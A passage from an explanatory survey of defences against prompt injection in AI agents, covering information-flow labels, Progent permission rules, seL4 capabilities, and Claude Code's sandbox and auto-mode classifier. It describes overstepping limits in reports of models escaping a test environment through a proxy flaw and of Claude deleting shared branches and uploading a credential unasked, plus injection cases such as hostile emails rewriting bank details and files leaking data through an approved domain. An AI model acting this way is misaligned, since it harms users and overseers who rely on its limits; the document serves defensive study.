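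Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on the same tasks. With its policies off, it completed 32 of 48 runs using GPT-5.2 and 34 of 48 using MiMo-v2.5. With its policies on, it completed 18 of 48 with each model and resisted every attack in the runs that finished. With its checks on, Randori completed 36 of 48 using GPT-5.2. The test had only 16 distinct tasks, so the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more in either direction.

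AgentDojo's attacks also no longer challenge recent models much. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes another agent that uses labels and may call tools freely until it reads untrusted data. Every model in that study resisted all 105 attacks on the Slack tasks, even with policy enforcement off. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that labels work. The proofs are more informative because they hold for attacks that nobody has tried yet.

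### FIDES in Microsoft and GitHub products

In May 2026, FIDES became part of Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes it as an experimental feature that developers must turn on. Once enabled, FIDES by default hides untrusted results in variables and sends questions about them to a quarantined model. Developers can turn off the hiding and rely on the policy checks alone, which is simpler and avoids the cost of a second model.

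The feature still has several limits. Once untrusted text enters the context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes that text. The quarantined model answers each question separately and cannot carry on a conversation. When a policy blocks a call, the user can approve it but does not get a full account of the labels that led to the block.

Connectors can also supply labels. Microsoft worked with GitHub to add them to the results from GitHub's MCP server, using a part of the protocol reserved for extra information. Applications that do not understand the labels can ignore them. On 18 May, GitHub's code had labelling rules for four kinds of result (pkg.go.dev, *ifc*, 2026). A later version has rules for 17 (pkg.go.dev, *Package ifc*). This code only attaches the labels, and other software has to enforce them.

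GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, is one program that can do so. Users can turn on an experimental mode that tracks the context's label and checks some of the tools in GitHub's connector. When the mode was announced, it did not cover the connector's other tools or any other connector. Microsoft has also released a gateway that adds labels to existing connectors, but someone has to write a labelling function and choose a policy for each tool.

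### Labels for shell commands

The policies described so far apply to tools with predictable effects, such as one that sends email. Coding agents also use the shell, which lets them run almost any program. A short command can start other programs, read hundreds of files and contact several servers, so software cannot reliably predict its effects.

*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends labels to the shell by watching each command as it runs. The software records which files the command opens and which servers it contacts, and combines their labels. It holds file changes in a temporary layer until the command finishes and the policy check passes. It checks network requests before they leave, since nobody can take back data that a server has received. The labels stay with saved files, so an agent cannot remove a restriction by saving data and reopening it in a later session.

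Kim and colleagues compared FLOWSH with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that an action was safe. On 17 office-style tasks, FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. In a separate test without approvals, none of 19 attack cases succeeded, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection.

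These labels are still coarse. FLOWSH gives everything from one server the same label, so a company's own code on GitHub and a stranger's bug report there are equally trusted.

### Who decides what is trusted?

All of these guarantees depend on the initial labels. If a tool marks a stranger's text as trusted, every later check will treat it as trusted. Some labels are easy to work out. For an email, mail servers can often authenticate the sender, and the recipients are a reasonable list of readers, although someone may have shared the message more widely.

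Other cases require judgement. GitHub's rules treat files in a private repository as trusted because only collaborators can change them, but treat issues as untrusted even in private repositories. Microsoft describes the same connector as treating issues from private repositories as trusted. The choice matters if, for example, an employee pastes a customer's email into an internal issue.

A small labelling error can also reverse a rule. A search may return issues from both public and private repositories, and the combined result should be labelled private. In *Add ifc label for search_issues tool*, gokhanarkan (2026), a developer on the project, at first labelled such mixtures public and wrote tests that expected that label. An automated review by Copilot raised three other points. A human reviewer noticed the error, and the developer corrected it before the code became part of the connector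 on 13 May. Under the original rule, a policy check that worked correctly could still have let private issues out.

Missing labels are a further risk because Agent Framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, the most permissive combination. This default makes the framework easier to adopt but conflicts with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, and Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be stricter. FLOWSH's example settings instead treat an unlabelled file as untrusted and readable only by the user.

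Strict defaults can produce what *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label explosion, in which all data ends up with every restriction and the labels no longer distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. The paper suggests that proof of origin, such as a signature on a software manual, could justify a less restrictive label. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could also relax a document's label after a classifier finds no injection in it. That would make the label only as reliable as the classifier, and they warn against weakening the guarantees too far. The 2026 survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* lists faster tracking and principled ways to relax labels as open needs.

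FIDES also treats the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the descriptions of tools as trusted. If a user pastes a stranger's email into a request, the email becomes trusted, although it would be untrusted if a tool had fetched it. A malicious connector could also hide instructions in a tool's description. Kolluri and colleagues place such attacks outside what PRUDENTIA is meant to stop. Developers therefore still have to decide which connectors to trust, and an application would need a way for users to mark pasted text as someone else's.

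## Progent and seL4: permission rules on each tool call

The labels in FIDES work only if software tracks every piece of data through the agent's run. Progent, a design from two University of California campuses, uses a simpler control. Just before a tool call runs, ordinary code checks the tool's name and arguments against a written rule. A November 2026 experiment used a coarser rule, a list of the functions each agent may call, and enforced it with seL4, an operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs.

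### A rule for a payment tool

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, build each rule from five parts. A rule allows or forbids a call, names one tool, sets conditions on the tool's arguments, gives a fallback for refused calls and has a priority. In simplified notation, a rule for a banking assistant could read:

```
allow send_money
when recipient in ["Landlord", "Electricity company"] and amount <= 500
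fallback return "Payment not allowed. Try another way to finish the task."
priority 1
```

If this is the assistant's only rule, it has the following effects:

| Proposed call | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send $120 to the electricity company | Allowed | Both conditions hold |
| Send $120 to an unlisted account | Blocked | The recipient is not on the list |
| Send $2,000 to the landlord | Blocked | The amount is above the limit |
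| Change the account password | Blocked | No rule allows this tool |
| Send $500 to the landlord twice | Allowed both times | The rule applies to each call separately |

Progent blocks the password change because it refuses any tool call that no rule allows, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. When several rules cover one tool, Progent checks them in order of priority, with prohibitions before permissions of equal priority. The first rule whose conditions match decides the outcome. This check doesn't use a model, so an agent cannot pay an unlisted account even if an injection has completely misled it.

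After refusing a tool call, Progent can end the run, ask the user what to do, or return a message to the model. Shi and colleagues return a message by default so that the agent can continue with the user's task.

Developers can add Progent to their own agent with about ten lines of code. People who use a finished product can instead route its connectors through a Progent proxy, which requires no change to the product. But the proxy cannot check calls to the product's built-in tools, because those calls do not pass through it.

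### Who writes the rules

Some rules suit every task. For example, a hospital's developers could forbid an agent from deleting the patient database, and Progent would block that call no matter what the agent had read. But a useful limit on payments depends on whom the user wants to pay each time, and few users would write a new rule for every request. Shi and colleagues therefore have a model write rules for each task from the user's request. These rules apply alongside any permanent rules from the developer or the user.

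The rules may also have to change during a task. If a user asks to pay a company again, the agent may first need to look up the company's account number. A developer can write a fixed update for this case, so that after a lookup in a trusted list, the payment tool accepts only the account found there. Otherwise, a model decides whether to revise the rules. It decides without seeing the result of the latest tool call, but it sees that result when it writes the revision, so a stranger's text in the result can influence the new rules.

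Using a model to write rules weakens the guarantee. Ordinary code still enforces the rules exactly, but they may not match what the user wanted. If the model omits a limit on who can receive payments, the code will allow payments to anyone.

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) measured such mistakes in another rule language, Rego. When a model wrote each policy in a single attempt, it made errors in 62.5% of the policies meant to deny an action, usually by leaving out the explicit prohibition. It also left out the necessary condition in 60% of the policies that depended on who owned a resource. Syntax checks do not catch these errors. Progent's default refusal would limit the harm from a missing prohibition, but not from a permission that lacks a condition.

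Progent checks each revision to the rules with a solver, a program that reasons about logical conditions. The solver checks whether the revision would allow any call outside the existing limits. If so, the revision needs approval. Otherwise, it only narrows the agent's access and takes effect automatically. Only 6% of the revisions in the tests were expansions, so a user would get few approval requests. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request or a careless approval can still give an agent more access than it needs.

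### Static and adaptive tests of Progent

Progent greatly reduced attack success in its developers' tests and in an independent one:

| Test | Agent's model | Attack success without Progent | Attack success with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Agent Security Bench, Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |
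| Part of AgentDojo, Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% | 4.2% |
| The same part, adaptive attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Not tested | 2.6% |

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo using only rules written by a model, and approved every expansion of permissions automatically to simulate a careless user. With GPT-4o, utility stayed close to that of the unprotected agent. When a security-conscious person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. The researchers left out two attacks that only steer the agent toward a different hotel, because Progent is not designed to stop them.

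In Agent Security Bench, the attacker can also add a malicious tool to the agent's collection. Most of the remaining failures involved tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules written by people reduced the attack success rate to zero.

Narisetty and colleagues ran the independent test in June 2026 with a small open model, which both ran the agent and wrote its rules. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and repeated the whole test three times. No attacks succeeded in the office workspace even without Progent, so the evidence comes from the other two settings, banking and Slack. Average attack success there fell from about 39% to about 6% with Progent.

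In this test, protection reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. The small model may have written poor rules, which would explain why the drop in completed tasks was so much larger than with GPT-4o.

The adaptive attack targeted the model that revises the rules. It did worse than the standard attack, perhaps because adapting it made it less persuasive to the agent. Narisetty and colleagues therefore caution that the 2.6% may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They tested one defence, one small model and one type of adaptive attack, and did not try attacks that use only permitted tools.

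Earlier adaptive tests support their caution, having defeated most of twelve published defences that had looked strong in static tests. Progent's figures likewise come from particular attacks, and a better attack could raise them. Even so, fixed rules should hold up better than classifiers, because rewording an email does not change a list of permitted recipients. An attacker would have to cause harm through permitted calls, influence whoever writes the rules or find a flaw in the software.

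*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader adaptive test, also run in June, of ten defences with five models. With GPT-4o mini, five of the defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, but of those five, only Progent did so against adaptive attacks. The success rate against PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, rose from zero to 28.0%. The simulated attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked. Stronger tests also give the attacker the model's internal weights and a large computing budget.

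Progent's utility may be a bigger problem than its security. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested defences on 60 longer tasks with an average of 33 tools, compared with about 20 in AgentDojo. Progent's performance dropped sharply because accurate rules are hard to write for so many tools. Li, Wen and colleagues count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan based on what it finds, so AgentDojo results probably understate how much Progent reduces utility in everyday work.

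### Capabilities in the seL4 kernel

A rule is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment through a flaw in the proxy that was its only way out. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) cites this incident and argues that a program small enough to verify should enforce an agent's limits.

seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls what every other program can access. It has about 10,000 lines of code. Machine-checked proofs show that the code does what its specification describes, and that a program can read or change only what its capabilities permit.

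Capabilities are the unforgeable tokens that Hardy recommended as a remedy for confused deputies. In seL4, each one gives a program the right to use a particular object, such as a tool. A program on seL4 starts with no permissions and can act only through the capabilities it receives, whereas on most operating systems it starts with the permissions of the account that runs it. The kernel stores capabilities in memory that no program can access, and a program refers to each one by its position in a table. If the position is empty, the kernel refuses the call. If an email leads a model to request a payment for which it has no capability, the request fails because the email cannot add one to the table.

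Alhindi built a demonstration team of five agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. Each agent and each tool runs as a separate program, and an agent needs a separate capability for each function it calls. The email agent can read the inbox but has no access to the bank. One agent can approve payments and another can make them, so neither can pay a supplier alone. Each capability also carries a number that identifies the calling agent to the tool, so a hijacked agent cannot pose as another in the bank's records.

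### Three configurations on AgentDojo

To measure the effect on attacks, Alhindi ran AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks with GPT-4o mini in three configurations. Each had 249 attack cases, repeated three times:

| Configuration | Functions the agent could call | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AgentDojo, without seL4 | All | 52% | 46% |
| seL4, unlimited | All | 48% | 46% |
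| seL4, designed | Only those the task needs | 7% | 43% |

Moving the agent to seL4 made little difference by itself. The success rate fell from 52% to 48%, which Alhindi attributes to random variation in the model's answers. Limiting the functions lowered the rate substantially, from 46–49% to 6–7% across the three runs. The model received descriptions of every function in both cases, so only the capabilities differed.

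When there was no attack, the agent completed 68% of tasks with all functions and 58% with the limited set. Some tasks failed because the model tried to call an unnecessary function and the kernel refused it. The difference in completion rates was not statistically significant, but the test had only 37 distinct tasks and could easily have missed a real loss of this size.

The kernel's refusals account for most of the fall in successful attacks. With all functions available, 358 attacks succeeded. When the functions were limited, the kernel blocked 233 of these by refusing a call the attack needed. Another 90 failed without a refusal, for example because the model did not follow the injection that time, and 35 still succeeded.

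In a harsher test, a script replaced the model and made every call the attack required. The attacks succeeded in 248 of 249 cases with all functions available and in 67 with the limited set. The latter rate, about 27%, is a better guide than the 7% to what the permissions guarantee, because it does not depend on how easily an injection fools GPT-4o mini. All the attacks that succeeded with the limited set used only functions the user's task needed.

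The limited sets came from AgentDojo's own solutions to the tasks, which Alhindi calls a best case. Someone who had to choose permissions before knowing the task would probably grant more. An ordinary tool filter with the same lists should have refused the same calls from a misled model. The kernel matters more if an attacker takes over the agent's code, because the compromised code could bypass a filter running in the same program.

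### What a verified kernel does not verify

The proofs apply to specific configurations of seL4, assume the hardware works correctly, and exclude leaks through timing. They do not cover Alhindi's prototype, a debug build that ran on an emulated processor. Researchers are still verifying the tool that creates the programs and gives them their capabilities. The prototype also relied on a program outside seL4 that passed requests to the model and could read every conversation.

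Even a fully verified system would leave the choice of permissions to people. The kernel can guarantee that the email agent never calls the payment function if the policy file does not grant it, but the kernel cannot check whether the file reflects what the firm wanted. The proofs also do not cover the bank tool's code, and the kernel does not check a payment's amount or recipient.

The permissions in this system are fixed before it starts, so the firm can examine every one in advance. This suits a team with one regular job, but not an agent that creates other agents as it works.

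### Whose authority a request carries

A check on a single call can miss how the request reached the agent. In the supplier-payment team, the email agent cannot use the bank, but it can pass text to agents that can. Alhindi examined this with Meta's Rule of Two, a guideline similar to Willison's trifecta. Under the rule, no agent should combine exposure to untrusted input with both access to private data and the power to change something or send data out.

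Each of the five agents followed the rule individually. Alhindi then had a program trace every path that text could take through the team. The team breaks the rule if untrusted text and private data can both reach an agent that can also change something or send data out. Four of the five agents met this condition.

In 23 of 40 live runs, a note in a hostile email reached the coordinating agent, and in 7 of those the coordinator changed a supplier's bank details. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with an ordinary parser that extracts only four fields from each invoice. In 40 further runs, no part of the note reached any agent.

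*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a system that tracks such paths while the agents work. It uses mandatory access control, in which central rules apply to every program and no program can change them. Each agent, tool and database has labels, and the rules specify which paths between them are acceptable. SEAgent can allow an action, block it or ask the user. In a smart home, for example, a rule could stop a guest's message from leading to a command to open the front door, even if the text passed through several agents first.

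SEAgent covers a confused deputy problem between two agents, in which an agent with few permissions asks one with more to act for it. A rule that checks only the final call would allow this, because the second agent is permitted to use the tool. In the benchmarks that Ji and colleagues used, SEAgent stopped every attack and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. However, those attacks were fixed in advance, and the design assumes that the tools are trustworthy.

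*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tracks people instead of paths. It permits an action only if everyone whose text influenced the action is allowed to perform it under the organization's existing access rules. In the paper's example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with information from Ben's report. Ava's request and Ben's report both influence the update, so both people need permission to make it. This resembles David C's rule for models that process a stranger's text.

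If *X* is the set of people who influenced an action and P(*u*) is the set of actions that person *u* may perform, the permitted actions are

Permitted(*X*) = ⋂ P(*u*), for all *u* in *X*.

Adding a person to *X* can only shrink this set, so the order of the agent's actions matters. If an agent reads a stranger's document and then tries to create an event in Ava's calendar, Conflux blocks this because the stranger isn't allowed to create one. The agent can avoid this by creating the event before it reads the document.

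Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also argue that a defence needs information about who wrote a text. If an authorized colleague and a stranger send the same words, a fixed filter that examines only the words must treat both messages alike, so it either accepts the stranger's request or refuses the colleague's.

The Conflux paper proves that no action under Conflux exceeds the permissions of anyone who influenced it, but the proof needs accurate records of every influence on the model. If someone copies a stranger's text into a new document, the records must still name the stranger. The paper's AgentDojo tests involved only reading data, so they provide no evidence about harmful actions. The paper also makes no claim about utility, which could suffer severely. Under a strict version of the rule, the supplier-payment team could not pay any invoice, because the supplier who wrote it has no permission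 to pay from the firm's account.

### Harmful uses of a permitted tool

About half of the attacks that still succeeded in the seL4 test used the payment function. The agent had that function because the user had asked it to pay a bill, and the capability did not restrict whom the agent could pay. A rule like Progent's could add that restriction, and Alhindi suggests combining the two kinds of control.

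*PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) proposes narrower permissions that cover only the specific operations a request implies. A user who asks an agent to send Bob $100 would authorize only that transfer, not every use of the transfer tool. This is easiest when the request contains all the details. If the user writes "pay the bill in this file", the agent has to get the recipient from the file, which an attacker may have altered. A rule that accepts any account listed in the file could let the attacker redirect the payment, while a rule that allows only known accounts would block a genuine new supplier.

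Requests that also leave the action open are even more dangerous. In the AutoDojo tests, Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever some text asked. They note that people usually leave out some details when they delegate a task, so rules often have to allow for information the agent has not yet found.

A list of known accounts also needs protection. The supplier-payment team had one, but the hostile email got the coordinator to change it with a function the coordinator was allowed to use. The attacker received no money in the test because the approvals still specified the old account, but the next payment would have gone to the new one. A dishonest supplier could also bill for goods that never arrived, using the correct account and a plausible amount. Permission rules would not catch this, so the firm would have to compare the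 invoice with its own orders and delivery records.

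## Claude Code: sandboxes, permission prompts and automatic approval

Permission rules suit an agent whose work someone can describe in advance. Programming is seldom that predictable, because a coding agent often learns which commands it needs only by trying things. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on a developer's computer, where it can read and edit files, run shell commands and use the network. At first, the developer had to approve risky steps one at a time. Anthropic added a sandbox in October 2025, and in March 2026 it let a model take over many of the approvals.

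### Asking before each step

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed approval to change a file, run most commands or reach the network. A user who asked it to fix a failing test had to approve the edit and then the command that ran the test, and both again if the fix didn't work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) argues that this was workable for developers, who can read shell commands and already install software from untrusted sources several times a week.

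Users developed approval fatigue within weeks. Anthropic's usage data showed that they approved about 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grew. Some may have stopped paying attention altogether.

Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, so even an attentive user would approve most of it. The 93% approval rate therefore does not prove carelessness. The share of harmful requests that users approve would be more informative, but Anthropic does not report it. The 93% rate does show how monotonous reviewing requests is, since a user who approves 13 out of 14 has to stay alert for the remaining one.

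Experienced users let Claude Code proceed automatically about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often while it works. Supervising this way depends on noticing when the agent goes off course, which becomes harder as its commands grow longer or when several agents work at once.

### File and network limits

Once the user has set the sandbox's limits, Claude Code can run commands within them without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes two kinds of limit, both enforced by the operating system. Commands can change files only in the user's working folder and its subfolders. They can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of approved domains and asks the user about new ones.

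The limits also cover every program that a command starts, directly or indirectly. This matters because a developer who approves a package installation sees one short line, while the package may run scripts that start other programs. As with the seL4 kernel, a forbidden operation fails regardless of what the model has read.

Each kind of limit needs the other:

| Limits in force | What a hijacked command could still do |
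|---|---|
| Files only | Read a private key and send it to an outside server |
| Network only | Alter a file that a program outside the sandbox uses, and reach the network that way |
| Both | Damage files in the project, or send data through an approved destination |

By default, the file limits mainly prevent unwanted changes to files. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation (as of May 2026), a sandboxed command can read almost the entire computer unless the user blocks particular folders. A command working on one project can therefore read unrelated private files, and only the network limit stops it from sending their contents elsewhere. Users can get closer to least privilege by blocking access to everything in their home folder except the current project.

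The network limit is also fairly coarse. If the user approves GitHub's domain, commands can send data to a site where anyone can open an account. The proxy does not decrypt traffic and relies on the destination name that a program supplies. Anthropic warns that a program might therefore reach servers that are not on the list. Organizations that need more protection can use a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

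### Gaps and exceptions

The sandbox applies only to shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules. When Claude controls the screen, it works on the user's real desktop, and the user approves each application.

Some developer tools do not work in the sandbox, and users can list them as exceptions. If a command fails because of the sandbox's restrictions, Claude Code may also ask to run it again outside the sandbox. The user has to approve this, which brings back the original problem with permission prompts when refusing would hold up the work. Administrators can turn off these reruns.

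If the sandbox cannot start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. This makes the product easier to use on many kinds of computer but goes against the principle of fail-safe defaults. Companies can configure Claude Code not to run commands in this case.

Claude Code combines the lists of folders that an administrator, a user and a project each allow commands to change, so a user can also widen the limits by adding a folder that the administrator left out. Write access to folders that contain programs or startup files is particularly risky, because another process may later run what the agent wrote there.

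### What the 84% figure measures

In October 2025 Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. It did not say how many people used the sandbox, for how long, or what work they were doing.

The figure measures interruptions, not how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped. Fewer prompts might lead users to read the remaining ones more carefully, but Anthropic has not published evidence of this. The reduction depends on a mode that approves sandboxed commands automatically. In the other mode, the same limits apply but users still receive the usual prompts.

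### Keeping credentials outside

Anthropic introduced Claude Code on the web at the same time as the sandbox. In this version, each session runs in an isolated environment on a remote server, and the user's GitHub credential never enters it. Sending a code change to GitHub works as follows:

1. The program inside the sandbox sends the change to a proxy outside, using a limited credential that works only with that proxy.
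2. The proxy checks the credential and the content of the request, including whether the change goes to the branch chosen for the session. A branch is a separate line of work within a repository.
3. If the request passes, the proxy attaches the real credential and forwards the request to GitHub.

A hijacked agent cannot steal the real credential, because the sandbox does not contain it. The branch check also limits the agent's indirect use of that credential. The GitHub connector in Invariant Labs' demonstration had no comparable check. A hijacked agent on the web could still put harmful code in the permitted branch, so someone needs to review the change before it becomes part of the product.

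### Auto mode

The sandbox did not suit every developer, because new tools need configuring and tasks that require the network or the rest of the computer are hard to run inside it. Developers could also avoid prompts with a setting that disables all of them, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this unsafe in most situations. Auto mode is a compromise in which a model, rather than the user, reviews the riskier actions.

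Anthropic designed Claude Code's automatic approval around incidents at the company. In separate incidents, Claude misunderstood an instruction and deleted branches from a shared repository, uploaded an engineer's GitHub credential to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database. Each time, Claude took more initiative than the user wanted without having been attacked, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour.

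Auto mode sorts actions by risk:

- *Reading and searching.* These actions run immediately, as do commands that the user has approved through a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends known broad rules, such as permission to run any shell command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.
- *Edits inside the project.* These also run immediately, since developers can inspect them afterward in the project's version history.
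- *Everything else.* Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere go to the classifier.

The classifier is a Claude model, Sonnet 4.6 at the time of the announcement, with instructions for judging whether the user authorized an action. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring toward blocking. It reasons through the case and decides again only if the first decision is to block.

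The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve something. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, which is where a stranger's text usually enters. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address for "validation". The classifier receives the user's request and the agent's command to send the passwords, but not the file. It can block the command because the user did not ask for that.

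This is context separation for the reviewer, and it withholds some useful information from the classifier. If the agent tries to cancel a particular computing job, the classifier cannot determine whether the job's number came from a search or the agent made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for resistance to injection. The isolation is also incomplete because the agent writes the tool calls, so an injection that controls the agent can influence that part of the classifier's input.

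### What the classifier blocks

More than twenty default rules cover actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, turning off security logs, running code from outside repositories and skipping a required review. A few exceptions permit routine actions, such as installing packages that the project already names. By default, the classifier trusts only the repository the user is working in, but a company can add its own servers and services to the trusted list.

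The classifier's instructions are to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a whole group of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question, so it does not permit a change.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. If nobody is present to answer, it ends the session. These caps limit how often a misled agent can try again.

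A separate detector scans tool results for injected instructions before the agent reads them, and adds a warning to suspicious text without removing it. The classifier also reviews work that one agent passes to another. Without this review, any instructions the first agent invented would look as though they came from the user. If the classifier finds a problem when the second agent returns its results, it only attaches a warning.

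### Missed and wrongly blocked actions

Anthropic published results for the quick decision alone and for the full process:

| Test | Type of error | Quick decision only | Full process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

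The second decision makes auto mode far less disruptive but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. Anthropic chose this balance because frequent false alarms would bring back the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove.

The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use and also the least certain. It amounts to about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed. The set of leak attempts is much larger, but Anthropic generated them instead of collecting them from attackers.

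In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

It is unclear whether auto mode is safer than approval by an ordinary user with approval fatigue, because nobody has published the rate at which such users approve dangerous actions. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all prompts and arguably worse for people who check every action carefully. It advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review for important infrastructure.

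### Judgement and fixed limits

The sandbox and the classifier protect against different mistakes. If a command tries to send a password to an unapproved server, the sandbox blocks the connection every time, unless the sandbox has a flaw. The classifier missed 5.7% of the synthetic leaks. If those misses were independent, an agent that kept trying until its third refusal would get a leak past the classifier about 16% of the time. Repeated attempts at the same action probably aren't independent, so the real figure could be lower or higher.

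The sandbox applies the same file and network limits whatever the user meant. Once the user has approved GitHub's domain, the network limit treats the deletion of a shared branch like any other traffic to GitHub. The classifier can block the deletion because the user's request was vague. It can also block a harmful command that stays within every file and network limit. The classifier is therefore useful inside a sandbox, and Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer of protection there, not a substitute for the sandbox.

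### Containment in three products

In its May 2026 account, Anthropic separates how likely a failure is from how much damage it could do. Better models make failures less likely, while wider access increases the possible damage. In a Gray Swan benchmark, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

Anthropic therefore tries to limit the damage first, and it chooses the limits partly by how well a product's users can judge what an agent is doing:

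| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What that code can normally change | Must the user judge commands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on the web | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files that disappear after the session | No |
| Claude Code | A sandbox on the developer's computer | The project folder | Yes, when a command needs approval |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders the user has shared | No |

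Cowork is an agent for general office work, and its users may not be able to read a shell command. It runs code in a virtual machine, which acts as a separate computer with its own operating system. That code can reach only the folders the user shares, and these can be read-only or protected against deletion. The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine, which receives a limited credential for each session that Anthropic can cancel independently.

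At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so no program outside it could grant an exception. But if the machine failed to start, Cowork could not respond, so Anthropic kept code execution inside and moved out the loop that runs the model. It also moved out connectors that run on the user's computer. The virtual machine does not restrict these connectors, which have the same access as other software the user installs.

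### Code that ran before the user agreed to it

Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before working in it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several flaws, three of which let a folder's contents take effect before the user had answered. In the simplest case, a downloaded project contained a settings file with a command to run at startup. Claude Code read the file as it started and ran the command before asking whether the user trusted the folder.

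Asking the user whether to accept a folder is useful only if nothing in the folder can act before they answer. Claude Code read the project's settings before the user answered, which was a failure of complete mediation. Anthropic changed it to read them only after the user accepts the folder, and advises other developers to treat local project files as suspiciously as requests from the internet.

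### A malicious request from a real user

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested whether an attack could come through a colleague by emailing an employee a prompt that looked like an ordinary request for help. The employee gave the prompt to Claude Code. Its setup steps included an instruction to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside server, which Claude did in 24 of 25 runs.

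All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result does not show how often such attacks succeed in general, but it does show a weakness in any control that relies on the user's intent. Because the employee had submitted the instruction, a classifier would have had little reason to consider it unauthorized. FIDES has a similar weakness because it trusts whatever the user pastes into a request.

Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment work in this situation. Limiting file access can keep the credentials out of reach, and limiting network access can block the transfer. With its default read access, Claude Code could have read the credentials unless the user or an administrator had blocked their folder.

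After the test, staff shared the prompt in Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff then added a distinctive string to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### Data that left through an approved address

An outside researcher found a way to get files out of Cowork through Anthropic's service. Cowork must contact this service to work, so the service's address was on the list of approved destinations. A malicious file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The network proxy allowed the upload because the address was approved.

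EchoLeak had used a similar gap in Microsoft's list of approved hosts. Anthropic now treats approving a domain as granting access to every function available there, including uploading files to a stranger's account.

Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that checks each request's credential as well as its address. It accepts only the credential Anthropic issued for that session, so a request with the attacker's key fails. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. The check has to happen on the user's computer because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish requests made through Cowork from other customers' requests.

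The fault was in software that Anthropic had written itself. The established tools beneath it, including the virtual machine, did not fail. Anthropic recommends such tools because attackers have tested them for much longer, although developers still have to write the code that connects them to an agent.

### Monitoring and persistent instructions

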